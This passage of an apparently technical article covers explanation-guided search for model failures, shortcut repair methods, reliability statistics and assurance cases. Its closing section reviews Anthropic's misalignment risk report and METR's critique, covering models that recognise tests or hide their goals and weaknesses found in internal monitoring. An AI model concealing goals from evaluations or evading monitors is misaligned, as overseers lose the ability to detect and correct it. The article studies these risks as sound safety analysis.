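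|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiles, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
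| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

Distillation ranked first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. It was the only method that helped much with classifying blond hair, where the shortcut is the person's gender. Last-layer retraining and group weighting, the two methods that use no explanations, had the lowest means.

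The asymmetric tissue images, from a collection called Camelyon17, are the exception. Distillation left average group accuracy at 75.4%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group weighting raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender looked through the counterfactuals and saw altered cells in some and altered colours in others, much as they expected. They couldn't tell what had gone wrong, because judging such images takes training in pathology. An engineer who relies on distillation in a specialised field could face the same problem and would need a fallback method.

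Both researchers have published work on distillation, and Bender helped to introduce it, so an independent comparison would be useful. They don't seem to have favoured it in their choice of settings, since they searched widely for good settings for projection and the penalty but mostly used the defaults for distillation. But their datasets suit a method that creates rare examples, because eight images per rare group give the other methods very little to learn from. Last-layer retraining and group weighting have done well in earlier studies with hundreds of such images.

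For every method except distillation, the results in the table also depend on knowing which group each image belongs to. When the researchers used labels from SpRAy instead, they had to leave out four of the nine datasets because the labels were too poor. With these labels, the penalty method reached only 68.8% on the follicles, worse than the unrepaired network.

Projection is a sensible first attempt when someone can label the shortcut reliably. It took a minute or two per run and improved results on every dataset, although often not by much. Distillation is better if the data contains very few examples of the rare combinations and an expert has time to check the counterfactuals.

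### Removing concepts and then retraining

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, give two reasons why an engineer can't fix a concept bottleneck model just by deleting a concept from the list it uses. The remaining concepts may still carry information about the deleted one, as "sand" does about "beach". And a model that relied heavily on the deleted concept may have learned little else, in which case its accuracy drops.

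After an expert marks the unwanted concepts, CBDebug records how strongly each one is active in every training image, then retrains the model. These values replace the group labels that other repair methods need, and they don't have to be sorted into "present" and "absent".

Next, the program gives each image a weight. It makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, which breaks any link between class and concept. It then trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs of label and concept values from real ones. If the classifier gives image $i$ a probability $\eta_i$ of coming from the shuffled data, the weight is

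$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1 - \eta_i}$$

Suppose half the images show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and 98% of each kind appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on land then make up 1% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled data. An ideal classifier gives such an image a probability of $25/26$ of coming from the shuffled data, so its weight is 25. A waterbird on water makes up 49% of the real data and gets a weight of about 0.5. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the class.

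But one waterbird on land now counts as much as 49 on water, so a few odd photographs can dominate training. CBDebug reduces this risk by also changing some of the common images. For example, it might blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water but leave a photograph of a waterbird on land unchanged.

Enouen and Galhotra tested the method on two kinds of concept bottleneck model, using datasets with known shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 26% over the original model, and results were also strong when a language model replaced the expert. The expert can only keep or remove a concept for the whole task, so the problem with snow, wolves and ski slopes remains. The method also can't remove a shortcut that isn't among the model's concepts.

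### Side effects

Moving the decision boundary to help one group can make the model misclassify more of another. When Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on the asymmetric Squares images with SpRAy's labels, the rare group improved so much that one of the common groups became the worst. Group weighting on the symmetric smiles raised average group accuracy from 51.3% to 56.3% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. An engineer who measured only the group they meant to help, or only the average, would have missed these changes.

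Overall accuracy may drop even when the repair works. Anders and colleagues expect this on ordinary test data, because the shortcut gives the right answer there. The original Squares network scored 97.5% on validation images with the shortcut, so a repaired network that got 94.5% of every group right would look worse on those images. Engineers should agree in advance how large a drop they will accept, or someone may reject a good repair because overall accuracy fell.

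Removing one shortcut may also lead the model to use another. Each of Delzer and Bender's datasets had one intended shortcut, and they leave open what happens with several. In their tissue images, for example, a network that can no longer use the colour cast might use the black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue. Distillation could in principle reveal both, because its counterfactuals for an image each change a different feature. With the other methods, an engineer has to repeat the search on the repaired model. For concept bottleneck models, Enouen and Galhotra mention the useful experiment of removing a valid concept on purpose to see what the model uses instead.

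During retraining, the model can also memorise the particular images that the search found instead of learning to handle others like them. HUDD's duplication increases this risk. If a cluster starts with 30 images and the largest has 262, each of the 30 appears about nine times. The network could memorise those faces and still fail on a new driver in the same pose. The engineer can't detect this from accuracy on the images used for the repair, so the test needs new images from the same region.

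The hardest problem in Delzer and Bender's study was choosing the settings. Most of their validation sets had only two images from each rare group, so a single image could change that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5. A badly repaired network that gets 30% of a rare group right has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. If an engineer tries 100 settings that produce networks this bad, about nine will get both right by luck.

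Differences between validation and test results affected the methods with many settings most. For blond hair in the asymmetric version, projection worked best at the first layer on the validation images but at the sixth on the test images. On the follicles, the selected version of projection scored 76.6%, while another that differed only in how the researchers computed the vector would have scored 81.1%. Group weighting gave steadier results, probably because it had fewer settings to choose from.

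When a rare group has too few labelled images to check a repair, the solution is to label more images rather than try a more elaborate repair. With 50 images from the group, the standard error of the model's accuracy on it is at most about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether a repair works. If an engineer can't find that many, it is safer to have a person decide cases in that region than to trust a retrained model that nobody can properly check.

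## What the search can contribute to a reliability claim

Once a repaired model has passed its tests, someone has to decide whether the system is reliable enough to use. In safety-critical industries, engineers justify this decision with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use.

An assurance case might claim that a gaze monitor, used by adults in cars with a particular camera, misses fewer than one in 10,000 episodes of inattention. The engineers would have to define a miss, list the conditions the claim covers, and show that their tests would probably have exposed a higher rate. A list of the faults they have found and fixed doesn't show this, because it doesn't show how many faults remain. After two teams each fix 20 faults, one model may have a single fault left and the other 500.

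### Regions that a random sample misses

Suppose drivers with a certain kind of reflective glasses appear in one of every 10,000 images. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 images contains none of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

There is a 37% chance that this sample contains no failures for an engineer to explain or group, however good the explanation method is. A sample would need about 30,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

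One image isn't enough for clustering. Take a more common region that makes up one in 1,000 inputs, and suppose the model fails on half of them. A random sample of 10,000 then contains five such failures on average. The actual number varies from sample to sample, and the chance of getting fewer than five is

$$P(X < 5) \approx e^{-5}\left(1 + 5 + \frac{5^2}{2} + \frac{5^3}{6} + \frac{5^4}{24}\right) \approx 0.44$$

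A model with 96% accuracy would make about 400 other errors, and most clustering methods cannot separate only three or four failures from them. The engineer needs about 18,300 inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least five failures.

### What a test without failures shows

If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

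$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. The calculation still works if there are a few failures, but the limit is higher.

| Failures in the sample | 95% upper limit | Limit for 10,000 tests |
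|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 0.030% |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 0.047% |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 0.063% |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 0.105% |

These limits apply to the average over all inputs. If the model always fails on drivers with reflective glasses, that adds only 0.01% to its failure rate, so it could easily pass the test with no failures and still be useless for those drivers. A claim about those drivers needs a separate sample of images. If the model makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen images of them, its failure rate for them is probably below 1%.

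The formula also requires the tests to be independent. Consecutive video frames look almost the same, so 10,000 frames from one drive provide much less information than one frame from each of 10,000 drives.

### Estimating the failures of unseen kinds

An engineer who has found and sorted many failures may want to know how often the model will fail in a way nobody has seen yet. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate for this kind of problem in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

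$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of random inputs and $f_1$ is the number of kinds of failure that appeared exactly once. Suppose a model makes 400 errors on 10,000 inputs. An engineer sorts 392 of them into 12 kinds, each with several members, and finds that each of the other eight is the only one of its kind. The estimated chance that the next input causes a new kind of failure is 8 in 10,000, or 0.08%. Dividing 8 by the 400 errors instead gives the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, which is 2%.

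The estimate works because kinds that appeared once are about as rare as kinds that just missed appearing. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$, the averages over many samples are

$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad E[U] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

where $U$ is the true chance of a new kind. The two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$ in each term, which is close to 1 for rare failures.

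Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend this estimate for deciding when to release software. The word "bound" in the title is too strong, because the estimate exceeds the true value only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects, the estimate was too low in 47% of samples of 25 reports and in 43% of samples of 50. They acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and point to published inequalities that add a margin for sampling error. An assurance case should include such a margin.

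If no kind appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, but the true value may be higher. When a test finds no failures at all, the limit of $3/n$ is the safer figure.

The estimate also depends on how the engineer groups the failures. Splitting one cause into several small groups can raise $f_1$, and merging unrelated errors lowers it. The formula counts only the isolated points that DBSCAN leaves out as noise, so an engineer who uses only the finished clusters will get an estimate of zero. The engineer has to count each isolated error as its own kind until someone finds another like it.

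Software testers have used the same formula since Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as the discovery of species. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if a long run of automatic tests has revealed no error, the estimated chance of finding a new species also limits the chance that the next test will reveal an error. This is because the first error would be a new species, so it can't be more likely than a new species of any kind. The same limit doesn't hold for a neural network if each group of similar explanations is treated as a species, because the network can fail on an input whose explanation falls in a familiar group.

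### Why the search's own inputs don't belong in these formulas

All these calculations require inputs drawn at random from the situations the system will encounter. A directed search picks inputs because they seem likely to fail, so its failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

The model described earlier made 400 errors on 10,000 images, including 60 on the 100 images of dark-clothed pedestrians at dusk. After noticing the problem, an engineer tests it on 900 more such images, and it gets 540 wrong. Pooling the results gives 940 errors in 10,900 images, or 8.6%, although the model hasn't changed and its error rate in use is still about 4%.

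The extra images are still useful if the engineer weights them correctly. Dusk images make up 1% of use, so the overall error rate is

$$0.01 \times \frac{600}{1{,}000} + 0.99 \times \frac{340}{9{,}900} \approx 0.040$$

The larger dusk sample also reduces the standard error of the dusk error rate from 4.9 to 1.5 percentage points. This works only if the engineer picks the extra images at random from all available dusk images and knows how common dusk is. The failing images that SEDE creates in a simulator meet neither condition, because they are not a random sample and nobody knows how often such images would occur on the road.

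The same objection applies to counting kinds of failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that how often a fuzzer (a program that generates huge numbers of test inputs) triggers a defect depends on how it generates inputs, whereas reports from a random group of users reflect how people use the software. Bug databases cause a different problem. Teams often record each defect only once, in which case every kind has exactly one report and the formula gives 100%.

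### Why a repaired model needs a new sample

Retraining can change a model's answers on any input, so a reliability estimate for the old version doesn't apply to the new one. Rerunning the old test doesn't solve this if the engineers used its errors to choose the repair.

A repair can also expose failures that the original failure had hidden. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a software defect to a closed door, because users can't encounter the defects behind it until someone fixes it. Similarly, if a cup-stacking robot drops the first cup in 5% of attempts, nobody learns how it would have handled the second cup in those attempts. After the repair, it might fail on the second cup in all of those attempts, even if the earlier estimate for unseen failures was only 0.1%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore treat each estimate as valid only until the software changes.

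Engineers should therefore set aside enough random, labelled data for at least one test of the final version, and keep that data away from everyone involved in the search and repair.

### Limits of the search itself

A larger search won't show how a model handles situations that nobody has collected or simulated, such as snow when all the images are of dry roads. Fahmy and colleagues say that clustering makes safety analysis robust to an imperfect test set only "to some extent".

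Some failures have explanations that look normal. A chest X-ray model may focus on the correct part of the lung but misread what is there, so the heatmap resembles that of a correct answer. An engineer would need a label to see that the answer is wrong. A shortcut present in every image, like the artificial edges on the brain scans, also produces explanations that don't stand out.

Conditions also change after testing. Suppose a model always fails on drivers who wear reflective glasses. If the share of drivers who wear them rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the model's failure rate from this cause will rise from 0.01% to 1%. The model and the region where it fails are the same, but the old test sample no longer represents the drivers.

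A person also has to judge which reasons are bad. Even with the best procedures that Attaoui and colleagues compared, engineers still have to name the cause of each cluster. Experts may disagree even when the explanation is clear, as they could about the networks that relied on the brain's outline. Testing more scans from the same source or calculating a confidence interval won't settle such a disagreement.

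### What the search adds to an assurance case

The search is most valuable for identifying hazards. Once engineers know what a group of failing inputs has in common, they can estimate how often the situation occurs, how much harm it could do, and what would prevent that harm. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a camera system that monitors car seats and mistakes bags in child seats for children. This may happen often, but it causes false alarms rather than injuries. An error in tracking the driver's gaze could be more serious if it stops the car from noticing that the driver isn't watching the road. If retraining doesn't stop the system from mistaking bags for children, the manufacturer could add a radar sensor.

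This analysis has to cover the whole system, because a wrong answer may be harmless if another sensor overrides it, and several small errors in a row may cause an accident. Attaoui and colleagues tested networks in isolation, which they distinguish from testing the vehicle or other system that contains the network.

A finding can also justify limits on use. If a model does badly at dusk, the developer can restrict it to daylight or hand dusk images to another sensor. The assurance case then has to show that the system recognises dusk reliably. In the pedestrian example, dusk images make up 1% of use and the model gets 60% of them wrong, so they account for errors on 0.6% of all inputs. If a detector catches 80% of dusk images and the fallback handles those correctly, errors remain on

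$$0.01 \times 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.0012$$

or 0.12% of all inputs. The run-time flags described earlier could act as such a detector, but only after the engineers have measured how many inputs they miss.

Engineers can also use known failing groups to decide where to spend their testing budget. A random sample of 10,000 images may contain just one driver with reflective glasses. Once the search has shown that the model fails on such drivers, the engineers can recruit 100 of them and learn far more about this failure than they would from another 10,000 random images.

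Finally, the search can help show that a particular fault is gone. Suppose the repaired model makes three errors on 300 fresh images from a region where it used to fail 60% of the time. With 95% confidence, its error rate there is now below about 2.6%. If the fault was a shortcut, the assurance case should also include the results of adding the shortcut feature to other images. These results are strong evidence about one fault, but the random sample from ordinary use is still needed to check that the repair hasn't caused others.

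### Where this fits in standards and law

The most relevant car standard is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a camera or a recognition model isn't good enough for the situation. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Explanation-guided search can find unknown hazardous scenarios, which engineers can then remove or control. To argue that few unknown hazards remain, they need other evidence, such as long periods of representative driving.

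HUDD's developers worked with the 2019 version, ISO/PAS 21448. Fahmy and colleagues write that under this version, engineers could set a numerical accuracy target to show that unsafe situations were unlikely, but meeting the target was not enough.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers training data, testing, safety analysis, monitoring after release and the assurance argument. A group of inputs on which the model fails could supply evidence for the safety analysis and lead to new data requirements.

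Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a more detailed procedure in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, usually called AMLAS. It builds the assurance case in six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Verification data must be independent of development data. Explanation-guided search therefore belongs mainly in development, where engineers can look at as many errors as they like. During verification, a second search on the final model can suggest additional tests, but its inputs can't replace the independent sample.

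Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, for which the article suggests backup or fail-safe plans. The article sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require a search of this kind. However, Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, and a provider could use the search to find conditions in which accuracy drops.

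These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to most car systems, because the Act leaves those to separate vehicle-approval rules.

### Comparison with statistical testing and formal verification

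Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model behaves correctly on every input in a defined set. The simplified Squares model from the previous section gives a small example. After the repair, it answers "bright" whenever

$$0.9f + 0.1b - 0.5 > 0$$

where $f$ is the brightness of the square and $b$ that of the background. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the model never calls a square bright if $f$ is 0.4 or less. The score is highest when $f = 0.4$ and $b = 1$, where it is $0.36 + 0.1 - 0.5 = -0.04$. This is negative, so the model gives the right answer for every such square on every possible background. No amount of random testing could establish that with certainty. If the engineer extends the claim to $f = 0.45$, the highest score becomes 0.005, and the calculation has found a failure.

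Real networks need specialised software for such proofs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a program called Reluplex and used it to check networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes only five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. Photographs are much harder, because no formula defines the set of all pictures of a pedestrian at dusk. Engineers can instead prove that small changes to the pixels of a given picture don't change the network's answer, but that proof doesn't cover pictures of other pedestrians.

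| Method | What a good result shows | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-guided search | A particular kind of failure exists, and often its likely cause | Varied inputs and people to interpret the groups | Failures absent from the input pool or with normal-looking explanations |
| Random testing | The average failure rate is probably below a limit | A large labelled sample from actual use | Rare regions and later changes in use |
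| Formal verification | No failure exists anywhere in a defined set | A mathematical definition of the inputs and the right answers | Everything outside the set |

The methods work best together. A search might reveal that a model relies on background brightness. If engineers can express brightness in numbers, as in the Squares example, they may be able to prove that a repair works for every background. Random testing then measures the failures that remain in actual use.

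### Should explanations count as safety evidence?

Researchers disagree on this question in medicine, where a model may have good test results that no doctor can explain. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that doctors can't rely on current explanations to decide whether to trust a model's decision about an individual patient. A heatmap doesn't show what the model detected in the highlighted area, so doctors may assume it detected what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough testing, including at other hospitals, as a more direct way to establish that a model is safe.

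The case for explanations is strongest where the test data are misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients, yet testing on a random sample of the same records would have confirmed it. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule, and they decided against using a more accurate neural network partly because it might have learned similar patterns they couldn't see.

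But the rule was the model's actual logic, whereas a heatmap only approximates what a neural network does. The example is therefore better evidence for using models that people can read directly than for adding explanations afterwards.

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) built a safety argument for a model that helps decide when to take patients off a ventilator, and included explanations among the evidence. They concluded that explanations are valuable in such an argument but can't establish safety by themselves.

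An assurance case should treat worrying and reassuring explanations differently. An explanation that suggests a dangerous shortcut is reason enough to delay a release while engineers test whether the model uses it. A sensible-looking explanation deserves much less weight, because a faulty model can produce one too. An assurance case that relies on explanations should include the results of faithfulness tests on the model being assessed.

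### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A recent dispute over language models was about whether the tests would have detected a problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles an assurance case, with eight main claims and a list of limitations. One part concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend. Some misalignment might appear only in certain contexts, much as an image classifier fails only in certain input regions. The listed limitations include the possibility that such cases are harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

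The report also claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across many contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments support this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and direct assessments of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they are reasonably independent, but some could fail at the same time if a model can hide its goals from every test.

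METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

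The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change while the company was reviewing it. The concern had come up before, in March, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and the main disagreement was over how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was.

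A simple calculation shows why sensitivity matters so much. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a serious fault before the search and $d$ the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the fault exists is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

If $\pi$ is 10% and $d$ is 90%, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault to 1.1%. If $d$ is only 15%, a clean result barely lowers it, to 8.6%. In Anthropic's experiment, auditors with natural language autoencoders but no training data found the fault no more than 15% of the time. That experiment involved one artificial fault, so it doesn't provide a precise estimate for the company's full assessment, which combines many methods.

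Developers can estimate $d$ by planting faults and asking people who don't know about them to search. Planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise in training, so developers should treat the measured detection rate as optimistic when they use it in an assurance case. Outside teams can also attack the safeguards. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.
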